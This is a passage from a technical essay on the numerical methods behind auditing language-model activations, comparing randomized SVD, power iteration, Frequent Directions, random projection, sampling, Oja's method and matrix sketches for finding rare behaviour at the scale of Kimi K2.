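The leading directions also may not be the useful ones. Li and colleagues kept only the top 10 directions of OLMo-2-7B's final representations, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 97% to 16%. Removing the top directions instead made little difference. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that three components held over 90% of the variance in early layers, yet predictions of whether the model's answers were correct kept improving up to 100 components, the most it tried. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, in recent benchmarks for detecting concepts. PCA did better than SAEs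 in some tests of locating where a model stores information. So even a perfect calculation of the top 100 directions might leave out much of what an auditor wants.

### Extra passes when singular values fall slowly

Power iteration is the standard remedy when the energies decay slowly. After orthonormalizing the totals, the program multiplies them by AᵀA, which scales the part along each direction by that direction's energy. In the four-token table, this turns (6.5, 5.5) into (601, 599). The wanted direction has an energy of 100 and the unwanted direction, (1, −1), has an energy of 2, so the unwanted part shrinks from 1/12 of the wanted part to 1/600. The loss falls from 2.68 to 2.0003.

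Halko and colleagues give a rule of thumb that q power iterations reduce the basic method's error from C times the best possible to C^(1/(2q + 1)) times. A factor of 50 becomes 3.7 after one iteration and 2.2 after two. They recommend orthonormalizing again between multiplications, since rounding otherwise destroys the weaker directions. Without this step, two iterations in 32-bit arithmetic would lose directions with singular values below about 4% of the largest, which is a serious risk when very large activations inflate the largest value.

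Block Krylov iteration does the same multiplications as power iteration, but it keeps every set of totals it computes instead of only the latest, and looks for the best directions in all of them together. From the same random start, it can't do worse than power iteration, because its search includes everything power iteration would have found. It needs more memory, but that is a minor concern here.

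Tropp and Webber compare the methods in *Randomized Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix Approximation* (2023). One of their tests uses a matrix of 10,000 rows and columns with a few strong directions and added random noise. The noise changes each entry by only about 0.002 but creates a long tail of singular values. For the top-left entry, which should be about 1, basic randomized SVD returned 0.27 with 100 random columns and only 0.78 with 1,000. With 100 columns and five multiplications, power iteration returned 0.997 and block Krylov 0.999.

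If an auditor has to rerun the model for each pass over the data, the cost depends on the number of passes. Halko and colleagues count 2(q + 1) passes for q power iterations. With activations, q + 2 passes are enough, because the program can use each activation for two successive multiplications while it is in memory. At Goodfire's speed, each pass over Kimi K2's training set costs about $5 million.

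The table applies Tropp and Webber's bounds to the joined layers of Kimi K2, with 201 random columns and energy that falls as 1/j. Each entry is an upper bound on the root-mean-square spectral error, divided by the smallest possible error with 100 directions.

| Passes over the data | Power iteration | Block Krylov |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (basic method) | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
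| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The third pass brings most of the improvement. If the tail were flat, the first two rows would be 661 and 8.7, and the third pass would matter even more. Block Krylov's advantage appears only from the fourth pass, and by then the exact method is competitive. Building the full second-moment matrix for the joined layers takes about as much compute as three extra runs of the model if the code exploits symmetry, so the exact method takes the compute of about four runs in total. An auditor with enough memory for that matrix has little reason to make a fifth pass. More passes make sense if the activations are already on disk, or if the data has too many columns for any second-moment matrix, as with gradients.

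Extra columns take much less compute than extra passes. Using 2,000 columns adds under 3% to the compute of the first pass and brings the expected Frobenius error to within 3% of the error from the best 100 directions. That is enough for an auditor who cares only about total error. The extra columns help less with spectral error. They reduce the two-pass limit from 29 to about 7, while a third pass with 201 columns reduces it to 3.1.

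The same reasoning applies to block size, the number of columns the program multiplies at a time. Chen, Epperly and colleagues prove in *Does block size matter in randomized block Krylov low-rank approximation?* (2025) that the total number of matrix–vector products needed is about the same for any block size from 1 to k. But a small block spreads those products over many passes over the data, so an auditor should use a large one.

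### A test on compressed models

Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Low-Rank Compression of Pretrained Models via Randomized Subspace Iteration*, replaced weight matrices in two image classifiers, VGG19 and a vision transformer, with low-rank approximations. The singular values of these matrices fall slowly, as those of activation matrices do. On a VGG19 layer, basic randomized SVD had about twice the best possible spectral error. One power iteration reduced this to 1.3 times the best possible, and three reduced it to 1.1 times. On a vision transformer layer, the basic method's error at rank 500 was more than four times the best possible.

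The effect on the whole transformer was much larger. When every linear layer was reduced to 40% of its full rank, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 16.8% with the basic method, 74.1% with one power iteration and 77.2% with three. The experiment used no oversampling, so the basic method would probably do better in careful use. At 20% of full rank, accuracy was below 7% with any number of iterations, because the rank was too small even when the SVD was computed accurately.

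*GlowQ* (2026) provides a milder example from a language model. It uses low-rank corrections to compensate for reduced numerical precision in LLaMA 3.2-3B. The exact SVD took 43 seconds and gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 8.16. Randomized SVD took about 5 seconds and gave 8.21 without power iteration and 8.16 with one power iteration. An auditor who already has a second-moment matrix can likewise perform power iterations on it without running the model.

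### Measuring the error afterwards

All these bounds depend on the tail of the singular values, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. It is more useful to measure the error of the approximation the algorithm produced, and much of this takes almost no extra computation.

The Frobenius error can be computed exactly. The program can add up the total energy of the activations during any pass, then subtract the energy that the chosen directions capture, which the final projection gives. The result is the squared error. In the four-token example, the total is 102 and the direction (6.5, 5.5) captures 99.32, which leaves the 2.68 given earlier. The Frobenius error is also an upper bound on the spectral error.

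Halko and colleagues describe a test that lets an auditor check the error before starting the second run. The auditor sets aside, say, ten of the random totals from the first pass and doesn't use them to choose directions. The program then removes from each of these totals the part that the chosen directions can explain and measures the length of the remainder. With ten totals, the spectral error is at most eight times the longest remainder, except with a probability of one in 10 billion. This limit is loose when the tail is long, because a typical remainder is then about as large as the whole Frobenius error, but it is enough to show that 120 directions are far too few.

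Halko and colleagues also use the test as a stopping rule, adding random columns until ten remainders in a row are small. If each new batch of columns requires another run of the model, drawing more columns than needed at the start takes less compute.

Leave-one-out estimation estimates the error without setting any totals aside. It removes each random column in turn, works out the approximation that the others would have given, tests it on the removed column, and averages the results. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) shows how to do this from a by-product of the standard algorithm, without repeating the calculation for each column. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of columns and doesn't depend on the size of the table, so 120 columns take a few million operations. The result is an estimate of the mean-square error, not an upper limit.

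### Accurate reconstruction, unreliable directions

An approximation can have a small error even when its individual directions are wrong. Suppose a table has two perpendicular directions with singular values of 10 and 9.9. The best single direction leaves a Frobenius error of 9.90, and a direction 45 degrees between the two leaves 9.95. The second error is only 0.5% larger, but an auditor who tried to interpret that direction would be interpreting an equal mixture of the two original ones.

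Wedin's theorem limits how far computed singular vectors can be from the true ones, based on the error and the gap between a direction's singular value and the nearest other singular value. In Tropp and Webber's version, the squared cosines of the angles between the true and computed vectors, one for the left singular vector and one for the right, add up to at least 2 − 8 × (error/gap)². If the gap is much larger than the error, the sum is close to 2 and both computed vectors are nearly right. If the error is half the gap or more, the lower bound is zero or negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

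The spectra measured in language models have very small gaps between neighbouring singular values. If energy falls as 1/j, the 50th and 51st singular values differ by about 1%. Any approximation with 100 directions then has a spectral error of at least a tenth of the largest singular value, and only the first direction has a gap more than twice that error. The theorem is pessimistic here, since an exact SVD cut off at 100 directions has the same error and recovers all of them exactly. Power iteration and block Krylov can also find leading directions accurately when the theorem gives no guarantee.

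An auditor can still make claims that don't depend on separating near-ties. The singular values are stable, because each is off by at most the spectral error. The space spanned by a group of directions is also stable if the singular values drop clearly after the last one, even if the directions inside it are arbitrary. *Efficient error and variance estimation for randomized matrix computations* (2022) describes a check that uses the leave-one-out approximations to estimate how much such a space would change with different random numbers.

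That check covers only the randomness of the algorithm. When two singular values are nearly equal, adding a few documents to the dataset can also rotate the corresponding directions, even with an exact SVD. Before claiming that the 57th direction represents a particular concept, an auditor should check whether it reappears in a different half of the data.

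## Sketches that read the data once

Randomized SVD reads the data at least twice, which usually means running the model again. A second pass is sometimes impossible, for example when a company monitors live conversations that it has promised to delete. A single-pass method processes each activation once, using it to update a small summary and then discarding it.

The second-moment matrix AᵀA is already a summary of this kind, and for a single layer it is so small that approximating it would save little. The table that joins all 61 layers of Kimi K2 is a better test, because it has 437,000 columns and its second-moment matrix takes up 765 GB. The examples below again assume that the energy of the table's jth strongest direction is proportional to 1/j, so the strongest direction holds 7.4% of the total.

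### Frequent Directions

*Frequent Directions* (Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) adapts an old method for counting words with fewer counters than distinct words, replacing words with directions and counts with energy. In the original method, each new word takes a free counter, and if none is free, the program lowers every counter by one. A count can never be too high, and it can't be far too low because each lowering uses up many counts at once and so can't happen often.

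The program keeps a sketch B with ℓ rows, the last of which is always empty. For each activation, it does the following:

1. It puts the activation in the empty row.
2. It computes the SVD of the sketch and replaces the rows with perpendicular ones, ordered by energy.
3. It subtracts the energy of the weakest row from every row, which empties the last row again.

If ℓ = 2 and the four tokens are (5, 5), (4, 4), (3, 3) and (1, −1), the first three point the same way, so they merge into one row with an energy of 100 and nothing needs shrinking. The fourth token has an energy of 2 in a perpendicular direction. The program subtracts 2 from the energy of both rows, which removes the fourth token's row and leaves one row, (7, 7), with an energy of 98. The sketch therefore understates the energy by exactly 2 in every direction.

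The general guarantee concerns ‖Ax‖², the total energy of all the tokens along a direction x of length one. For every such x and every k below ℓ,

0 ≤ ‖Ax‖² − ‖Bx‖² ≤ (tail energy after k directions) / (ℓ − k).

In the example, k = 1 gives 2/(2 − 1) = 2, so the bound is tight. The bound holds because each shrinking step removes the same amount of energy from ℓ perpendicular directions. If these amounts add up to Δ over the whole run, the sketch loses ℓΔ in total but at most Δ in any one direction. The table's top k directions therefore account for at most kΔ of the loss. At least (ℓ − k)Δ must come from the remaining directions, which hold only the tail energy, so (ℓ − k)Δ is at most the tail energy.

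The shrinking prevents a serious failure that can occur in incremental PCA, an older method that keeps the top k directions after each new row and drops the rest. *Relative Errors for Deterministic Low-Rank Matrix Approximations* (Ghashami and Phillips, 2018) gives an example. In a small version of it, the first token has an energy of 100, and a thousand later tokens each have an energy of 25 in one perpendicular direction. Incremental PCA with k = 1 discards every later token, because 25 is less than 100, and so misses 25,000 of the 25,100 units of energy. In Frequent Directions with two rows, the first four later tokens shrink the old direction to zero, and the remaining 996 add 24,900 units in the new direction.

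The program can add up Δ as it runs, so the auditor doesn't need to know the tail energy to bound the error. The true energy along any direction x lies between ‖Bx‖² and ‖Bx‖² + Δ. *Efficient Preconditioned Optimization Methods with Frequent Directions* (2026) describes a variant that adds the subtracted energy back. In the four-token example, this happens to recover the second-moment matrix exactly.

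Recomputing the SVD for every token would be slow, so Ghashami and colleagues also give a version with 2ℓ rows that computes the SVD and shrinks the rows only when all of them are full. For the joined layers of Kimi K2 with ℓ = 1,000, this version needs 3.5 GB of memory and, by a rough count, about 8% of the compute of the forward pass. If the energy of the jth strongest direction is proportional to 1/j, the sketch can lose at most about 0.07% of the total energy in any one direction. Directions weaker than about the 107th could therefore be lost completely, but stronger ones must keep some of their energy.

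Frequent Directions also bounds the total error. The best k directions in the sketch leave a squared error of at most (1 + k/(ℓ − k)) times the tail energy. With ℓ = 1,000 rows and k = 100, that is at most 11% above the best possible. Two-pass randomized SVD needs 1,000 random columns for the same guarantee, which holds only on average and only if the auditor keeps all 1,000 directions. However, its second pass gives each token's coordinates along the chosen directions, which Frequent Directions doesn't record.

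A small total error doesn't guarantee that the strongest direction is right. Kacham and Woodruff (2024) point out in *Approximating the Top Eigenvector in Random Order Streams* that Frequent Directions can return a direction nearly perpendicular to the true one. Suppose three perpendicular tokens arrive with energies of 100, 60 and 60, and the sketch has two rows. The second token reduces the first to 40. The third then reduces the first to zero and is left with 20. The sketch contains only the third direction, although the first was the strongest. This failure is much less likely with 1,000 rows. Under the 1/j pattern, the gaps between the ten strongest directions of the joined table are all larger than the maximum error.

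An auditor of live traffic may care only about the past week, and so need a sketch that discards old activations. *AeroSketch* (2026) notes that adaptations of Frequent Directions to sliding windows update more slowly than the original, especially when the allowed error is small.

### How small a sketch can be

Ghashami and colleagues prove that no method can meet the energy bound above with much less memory. Any summary that meets it needs a number of bits proportional to d × ℓ, even if the method can read the data any number of times.

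The proof is a counting argument over a family of tables. Each table has ℓ/4 equally strong directions of energy 1, and the second-moment matrices of any two tables differ by more than 1/2 along some direction. The bound allows an error of only 1/4, so a valid summary fits exactly one table in the family. The family is so large that identifying one of its tables takes on the order of dℓ bits.

A second lower bound covers total squared error. A single-pass algorithm that finds k directions with an error within a factor 1 + ε of the best must use on the order of kd/ε bits of memory, even if it is randomized and may fail a third of the time. Frequent Directions matches both lower bounds up to constant factors.

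### Random projection and CountSketch

A program can also mix the tokens' activations at random, rather than look for strong directions. It keeps m running totals, as in the first step of randomized SVD, but uses the totals themselves as the sketch.

The method works because random projection roughly preserves the lengths of vectors (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). For N vectors fixed in advance, about log(N)/ε² random dimensions are enough to keep every length within a factor of 1 ± ε. In an audit, each vector lists every token's score along one direction. The sketch replaces this vector, which may have trillions of entries, with m numbers.

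The four-token table shows why this works. Suppose the program keeps one total and multiplies each token by +1 or −1 at random before adding it. The true energy along (1, 1) is 100. Depending on the signs, the estimate is 288, 72, 32 or 8 with equal probability, and these average to 100. Along (1, −1), the estimate is always 2, the true value, because only one token has any energy in that direction. Averaging over more totals reduces the noise. With 1,000 totals and normally distributed random multipliers, the standard error is 4.5% of the true energy.

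That percentage is the same for weak and strong directions, whereas Frequent Directions can lose a weak direction altogether. An auditor who already has a direction needs neither method, because the program can add up the squared scores. Random projection helps when somebody proposes a direction after the activations are gone, provided they didn't use the sketch to choose it.

A guarantee that holds for every direction at once requires a much larger sketch. *Distributed Sketching for Randomized Optimization* (2022) gives the sizes needed for a subspace embedding, a sketch that preserves the energy in all directions to within a factor of 1 ± ε. For the methods it lists, the number of rows grows at least as fast as d/ε². For the joined layers with ε = 0.1, that is about 44 million rows before logarithmic and constant factors, compared with 437,000 rows in the exact matrix.

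CountSketch is the sparse form of random projection. For each token, the program picks one of the m totals at random and either adds the activation to that total or subtracts it. This takes about 437,000 operations per token for the joined layers, compared with 875 million for the dense version with 1,000 totals. The saving hardly matters here, because even the dense version uses only 1.3% as much compute as Kimi K2's forward pass.

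CountSketch can also be much less accurate. Ghashami and colleagues, who call it hashing, report that Frequent Directions gives more accurate estimates for the same sketch size. In *Streaming Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with an Application to Scientific Simulation*, Tropp, Yurtsever and colleagues (2019) call adding each token to a single total "disastrous" for their purposes, but found that adding it to eight was very reliable. One likely reason is that two strong tokens can't be separated if they share their only total, whereas two tokens rarely share all eight.

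### Keeping real tokens

Each row of these sketches blends many activations, so it can't be traced to a particular text. *Coresets and Sketches* (Phillips, 2016) distinguishes sketches from coresets, which are reduced datasets that can stand in for the full one and often consist of original items. An auditor who keeps a sample of real activations with their labels can read the corresponding passages and later apply a new probe or sparse autoencoder to the activations. Ghashami and Phillips looked for a version of Frequent Directions that keeps original rows, and showed that the obvious adaptations fail.

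The simplest useful scheme keeps each token's activation with a probability proportional to its squared length, and scales up the ones it keeps to make up for those it drops. Kacham and Woodruff prove that the sample then very likely gives the energy in every direction to within ε times the energy of the strongest direction. For ε = 0.1 and the joined layers, their formula gives about 109,000 tokens, or 190 GB. Frequent Directions can guarantee the same error with about 120 rows, so keeping real tokens takes far more memory.

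The correct probabilities depend on the strength of the strongest direction, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Kacham and Woodruff try many guesses at once, each twice the last, and use a small random projection to pick the best result.

Massive activations are a bigger practical problem. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a sample by length would consist mostly of the first tokens of documents. These tokens are of little interest, so an auditor should probably exclude them before sampling.

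Sampling by leverage score avoids this bias towards long activations. A token's leverage score is the largest share of the energy that it supplies in any one direction. In the four-token table, the scores are 0.5, 0.32, 0.18 and 1. The last token scores 1 because it supplies all the energy along (1, −1), so sampling by leverage is sure to keep it, whereas a draw by squared length would pick it only 2% of the time.

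Sampling by leverage also has a better guarantee, since it can produce a subspace embedding. *Distributed Sketching for Randomized Optimization* gives a sample size on the order of d log(d)/ε². For one layer of Kimi K2 with ε = 0.5, that is about 250,000 tokens before constant factors, or a few gigabytes. Uniform sampling can need far more. If one token supplies all the energy in some direction, the formula for uniform sampling gives a sample size equal to the whole dataset.

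Exact leverage scores depend on AᵀA, so the auditor must compute that matrix first and then read the data again. This is feasible for one layer, but for the joined layers the sample alone would take up about 40 TB.

### Oja's method

Streaming PCA uses the least memory. The best-known version, Oja's method from 1982, keeps a single vector w and nudges it towards each activation a in turn:

w ← w + η (a · w) a, then rescale w to length one.

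The step size η controls how far each token moves the vector. Suppose w starts at (1, 0), 45 degrees from the leading direction of the four-token table, and η is 0.1. The score of the first token, (5, 5), is 5, so the update moves w to (3.5, 2.5), which is less than 10 degrees from the leading direction. After all four tokens, w is about 1 degree away. For the joined layers of Kimi K2, w takes up 1.7 MB.

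Jain, Jin and colleagues (2016) analyse the method in *Streaming PCA*, assuming that the rows are independent random samples. With probability of at least 3/4, the squared sine of the angle between w and the true leading direction is at most about

C × V / ((λ₁ − λ₂)² × n).

Here n is the number of tokens, λ₁ and λ₂ are the average energies per token along the two strongest directions, V measures how much tokens vary, and C is a constant. Halving the gap between λ₁ and λ₂ therefore quadruples the number of tokens needed.

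This dependence is a problem for anyone who wants more than one direction. *Streaming PCA* (2026) describes a version that finds k directions by updating k vectors and making them perpendicular again after each token. The number of tokens it needs depends on the gap between the kth direction and the next. Under the 1/j pattern, the gap after the 100th direction is about 5,000 times smaller than the gap after the first. If the number of tokens still grows with the inverse square of the gap, finding the top 100 directions takes about 25 million times as many tokens as finding the first.

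The auditor also has to know the gap in advance to choose a good step size. *Streaming k-PCA* (2021) calls this "a serious limitation in practice", and the 2026 paper proposes averaging to avoid it.

Another way to avoid depending on the gap is to accept any direction with at least 1 − α times the energy of the strongest, as Gu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do in *Gap-Free Streaming PCA Beyond Rank-One Updates*. Oja's method finds such a direction with a number of tokens that grows as 1/α², whatever the gap. The paper's analysis also covers updates that average a batch of tokens, which is how a GPU would process them. It is limited to a single direction, and the case of several directions remains open.

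Activations are probably not independent, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and attention mixes information between them. In *Spectral Guarantees for Adversarial Streaming PCA*, Price and Xun (2024) allow any data in any order. They show that a variant of Oja's method still works if λ₁/λ₂ is larger than a constant times log(n) × log(d). For Kimi K2's training set and the joined layers, that product is about 400, while the 1/j pattern gives a ratio of only 2. They also prove that for any fixed ratio, there is a level of accuracy that no single-pass algorithm can guarantee without memory on the order of d². In the worst case, then, a sketch has little advantage over keeping the exact matrix. Real spectra may be easier to handle, because the hard cases have many weak directions of similar strength.

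If the rows of a matrix arrive in random order, Kacham and Woodruff's algorithm can approximate the top right singular vector when the ratio between the two largest singular values is only a constant. The algorithm divides the stream into blocks, uses each block for one step of power iteration, and stores rows with unusually large norms separately. An auditor can shuffle the documents, but the model reads each document from start to finish, so the activations for its tokens still arrive together rather than in random order.

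### Three sketches in place of a second pass

None of the methods so far can approximately reconstruct every activation after one reading. Tropp and colleagues do this with three random sketches:

- a set of k running totals, each a random mixture of all the activations
- for every token, k random mixtures of its coordinates
- a small "core" table with s rows and s columns, which mixes both the tokens and the coordinates, using fresh random numbers.

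The running totals yield k directions in activation space, as in randomized SVD. The per-token numbers yield k patterns of use across the tokens. The program must then find how strongly each direction goes with each pattern. Randomized SVD does this by reading the data again. Here, the program uses the core and the random numbers that produced it to solve a least-squares problem for the best-fitting k × k table of strengths.

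For a target of r directions, Tropp and colleagues' bound with k = 2r + 1 and s = 2k + 1 limits the average squared Frobenius error to six times the tail energy after r directions. The average Frobenius error is therefore at most √6, or about 2.4, times the best possible. *Sketchy Decisions* (2017) gives a factor of 3√2, or about 4.2, for an earlier method with two sketches, but that factor is for a result cut down to r directions, so the two aren't quite comparable.

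A factor of six is acceptable when the tail is tiny, as in many of the physical simulations that Tropp and colleagues had in mind, but it is far too large for the spectra of language models. With r = 100 and energy falling as 1/j, the tail of the joined table holds 62% of the energy. The bound therefore allows a squared error of 3.7 times the energy of the whole table, which is more than the error of an all-zero reconstruction.

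The auditor must also choose the sketch sizes before the run and cannot change them afterwards. Tropp and colleagues therefore add a small extra sketch to estimate the error after the run. They also advise keeping only the strongest directions of the reconstruction, because the weaker ones can be spurious.

The memory grows with the dataset, because the second sketch stores k numbers for every token. With r = 100, that is 201 numbers per token (about 0.8 KB) instead of 437,000. For Kimi K2's whole training set, the sketch takes about 12 PB and the activations would take about 27 EB, both at four bytes per number.

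### A trial on small neural networks

*Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring* (Antil and Verma, October 2025) adapts the three sketches to neural activations. Training normally stores activations to compute gradients. To save memory, Antil and Verma's method stores sketches instead and reconstructs approximate activations when needed.

On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, a four-layer network with 512 neurons per hidden layer reached 93–95% accuracy with sketches and 98% without. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, both versions reached 80%, but the version with sketches used them only in the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

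Antil and Verma's main result is a memory saving of 93–99% when monitoring gradients over time. For a 16-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, five full sets of gradients take 320 MB, while the sketches take 1.7 MB. Each additional full set takes more memory, so the percentage saved depends on how many sets the comparison includes. Exact second-moment matrices for the same 16 layers would take 67 MB however long the run lasted. Within a single training step, Antil and Verma calculate memory savings of 23–88% but report only modest gains in practice.

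The sketches distinguished a healthy network from one deliberately set up to fail. The stable rank, which is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, was 9.0 for the healthy network and 2.9 for the broken one. Since the sketches had only nine columns, they could not give a value above 9.0, so the healthy network's true stable rank could be much higher.

Antil and Verma state the √6 bound for their method, but it isn't clear that the bound applies. Tropp and colleagues' theorem requires the core sketch to be at least about twice as wide as the other sketches, and Antil and Verma make all the sketches the same width. They also replace the two-sided random mixing in the core with a simpler operation.

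Their sketches are also moving averages over batches, and this difference matters more for an audit. Averaging adds together unrelated examples that happen to occupy the same place in different batches. Old batches also fade, and with their usual setting of 0.95, a batch has less than 1% of its original weight after about 90 steps. This is suitable for monitoring training, but an exhaustive audit has to give every token its full weight.

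The MNIST network has 1.33 million parameters, about 780,000 times fewer than Kimi K2, and no attention layers. Antil and Verma leave transformers to future work. Their results show that sketches can track the general health of a small network, but are weak evidence about how well sketches would preserve a frontier model's activations.

### Combining sketches from many machines

A large audit runs on many machines, so each machine needs to summarise its own share of the data. Phillips calls summaries mergeable if two of them, made from separate datasets, can be combined into one of the same size without increasing the error bound.

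Random projections and CountSketches merge by addition, as exact second-moment matrices do. With the three-sketch method, the machines add their running totals and their cores, and concatenate their per-token numbers. The machines must all use the same random numbers to mix coordinates. Samples of tokens can be pooled if every machine used the same rule for its probabilities. To merge two Frequent Directions sketches, the program stacks them and shrinks the result back to ℓ rows. Ghashami and colleagues prove that the original bound then holds for the combined data.

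Results from running Oja's method on separate machines can't be merged, because the method depends on processing the tokens in one long sequence. When several directions are equally strong, two machines can return perpendicular answers that are both correct.

Making a summary mergeable increases the memory it needs. Price and Xun prove that any mergeable summary that reliably finds the strongest direction needs on the order of d²/R² bits, where R is the ratio λ₁/λ₂. In their hard case, R machines each hold many random vectors, plus one vector that they all share. The shared vector dominates the combined data, but no machine can identify it from its own data alone, so each has to keep a great deal of information.

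The table compares the methods on the joined layers of Kimi K2, with four bytes per number.

| Method | Passes | Memory | Guarantee | Deterministic? | Mergeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact second-moment matrix | 1 | 765 GB | Exact energy in every direction | Yes | Yes |
| Frequent Directions, ℓ = 1,000 | 1 | 3.5 GB | Energy never too high, and too low by at most tail energy/(ℓ − k), in every direction | Yes | Yes |
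| Random projection, 1,000 totals | 1 | 1.7 GB | Energy within a few percent, with high probability, for directions chosen without using the sketch | No | Yes |
| Sampling by length, 109,000 tokens | 1 | 190 GB | Energy off by at most 10% of the strongest direction's, with high probability, in every direction | No | Yes |
| Sampling by leverage, ε = 0.5 | 2 | About 40 TB, plus the exact matrix | Energy within 50%, with high probability, in every direction | No | Yes |
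| Oja's method, one direction | 1 | 1.7 MB | Close to the strongest direction, if tokens are independent and the gap is known | No | No |
| Three sketches, r = 100 | 1 | 0.35 GB, plus 0.8 KB per token | Average squared error at most six times the tail energy | No | Yes |

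## What an error bound says about rare items

A sketch's guarantee bounds the error in a total, such as the energy of all tokens along one direction. An auditor looking for rare behaviour needs to find a few tokens, and an error that is tiny relative to the total can still be larger than their combined contribution.

### How many tokens a sketch can lose

Suppose that m tokens use some direction, each with a squared score of s² along it. Together they add m × s² to the direction's energy. A Frequent Directions sketch can understate the energy in any direction by up to the tail energy divided by ℓ − k. It can therefore lose these tokens' whole contribution if

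m × s² ≤ tail energy / (ℓ − k).

For example, suppose a trillion tokens each have an activation with a squared length of 1, and the tail holds half of the total energy. (If the energy of the j-th direction in one layer of Kimi K2 falls as 1/j, the directions after the top 63 hold half.) With ℓ − k = 1,000, the error term is 500 billion divided by 1,000, or 500 million. If a tenth of each rare token's energy lies along the direction (s² = 0.1), up to 5 billion of these tokens can be missing from the sketch.

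That is 0.5% of the dataset. Collecting more text doesn't help, because the tail energy grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A direction the model uses on one token in a million adds only 100,000 units of energy, 1/5,000 of the error term.

Such losses also happen in ordinary cases. A sketch with about 1,060 rows spans at most 1,060 of the 7,168 perpendicular directions in one layer of Kimi K2, so it must show zero energy along more than 6,000 others. Enlarging the sketch doesn't solve this, because guaranteeing some trace of the one-in-a-million direction would take 5 million rows, about 700 times as many as the exact second-moment matrix has.

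An auditor with a known direction can still use the sketch to put an upper limit on how many tokens score strongly along it. If the energy along the direction is E, at most E/s² tokens can have a squared score of s² or more, since each of them contributes at least s² to E. The sketch gives an upper limit on E, and so on this number of tokens. In the example, if the sketch shows no energy along the direction, the limit is 5 billion tokens, which rules out a common behaviour but not a rare one.

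### Why exact PCA doesn't single out the direction

The exact second-moment matrix has no error term and includes every rare token's contribution. But ordinary tokens also have some energy along the rare direction. If the 500 billion units in the tail are spread evenly over 7,168 directions, each direction gets about 70 million, which is as much as 700 million rare tokens would contribute.

PCA ranks directions by energy, so it can isolate a direction only if that direction's energy differs clearly from the energy of those ranked next to it. If the background had equal energy in every direction, a slight excess would be enough. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the threshold in this example is about 60,000 rare tokens, if the tokens are independent.

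In real backgrounds, energy is uneven across directions. Under the 1/j pattern, the weaker half of the directions have energies from about 15 million to 30 million. A million rare tokens add only 0.1 million to the energy along their direction, so PCA would blend that direction with ordinary ones. Even if 700 million rare tokens doubled the energy along their direction to 140 million, about 750 ordinary directions would still be stronger, and an auditor reading the principal components in order would have to get through those first.

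### Scoring every token along a known direction

The result is very different if the auditor already has the direction and scores each token separately. With the same even background, an ordinary token's score has a variance of 0.5/7,168, or a standard deviation of about 0.0084. A rare token scores √0.1, or about 0.32, which is 38 standard deviations above the mean. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of a trillion is about 7 standard deviations above the mean, so the auditor could clearly identify even a single rare token.

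The token would stand out even if the probe were inaccurate. A probe 60 degrees away from the true direction halves the score, which still leaves the token 19 standard deviations from the mean.

This calculation assumes an even background. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) makes a similar simplification for token embeddings, treating the tail of a power-law spectrum as white noise, but that is a modelling choice, not a measurement of middle layers. If the energy in the jth strongest direction instead falls as 1/j, the result depends on where the rare direction lies. The same token is 7.8 standard deviations out along the 64th strongest direction, but only about 1 along the strongest.

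Assuming a normal distribution is more doubtful. If models store many rarely active features, as the work on superposition suggests, then most directions will have some tokens with very large scores. Without normality, the variance gives us only Chebyshev's inequality, which allows up to one token in about 1,430 to be at least 38 standard deviations from the mean. That is 700 million tokens in a trillion, the same as for PCA, because both calculations divide the background energy by s².

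An auditor may therefore get many false alarms and have to read the texts that triggered them. But exact scoring finds every token that scores above the threshold, however rare it is.

### Unusual tokens without a known direction

Sharan, Gopalan and Wieder (2018), in *Efficient Anomaly Detection via Matrix Sketching*, study how to find unusual rows without a direction chosen in advance. Their motivating example is a stream of measurements from machines in a data centre. They score each row in two ways, both based on the top k directions of the SVD.

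The rank-k leverage score measures how unusual a token is within the top k directions. It takes the token's squared score along each direction, divides it by the direction's total energy, and adds up the results. The rank-k projection distance is the energy that the token has outside those directions. For the four-token table with k = 1, the scores are:

| Token | Activation | Rank-1 leverage score | Rank-1 projection distance |
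|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 0.18 | 0 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

The odd token has no energy along the top direction, so only the projection distance reveals it. The full leverage score, which uses every direction, would also pick it out, but Sharan and colleagues avoid that score because it is highly sensitive to the smallest singular values.

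Their main algorithm reads the data twice:

1. During the first pass, it builds a Frequent Directions sketch. (A random projection or a sample of rows by length also works.)
2. It computes the top k right singular vectors of the sketch.
3. During the second pass, it uses these vectors to score every token.

The paper also covers an online version, which compares each token only with the tokens before it and needs one pass over the data. This would suit live traffic, although a behaviour that keeps recurring could start to look normal.

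An auditor needs the sketch only for wide tables, such as the joined layers of Kimi K2, because the exact matrix gives exact scores for a single layer.

### A bound for every token

Sharan and colleagues prove a pointwise guarantee, which holds for every token. The estimated projection distance differs from the true value by at most ε times the token's energy. The error in the leverage score is at most εk times the token's share of the table's total energy. If all the tokens' activation vectors have the same length, this second bound equals ε times the average leverage score.

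The guarantees require a gap between the energies of the kth and (k+1)th directions, because the scores have no definite value if those energies are equal. The paper also assumes that the top k directions hold at least 10% of the energy. That assumption isn't necessary, but without it the required sketch size depends on the table's stable rank.

For the projection distance, the sketch's error must be at most ε² times the gap. With Frequent Directions, this means that

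ℓ − k ≥ tail energy / (ε² × gap).

With k = 100, activations easily meet the 10% assumption under the 1/j pattern. The gap is the problem. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* models the spectra of feed-forward activations as smooth power laws, with no sudden drop that would suggest a natural k. For the joined layers with ε = 0.1, the formula gives these sizes under the 1/j pattern:

| Directions kept (k) | Rows in the sketch | Memory |
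|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 4.4 GB |
| 10 | 117,000 | 205 GB |
| 100 | 8.5 million | 15 TB |
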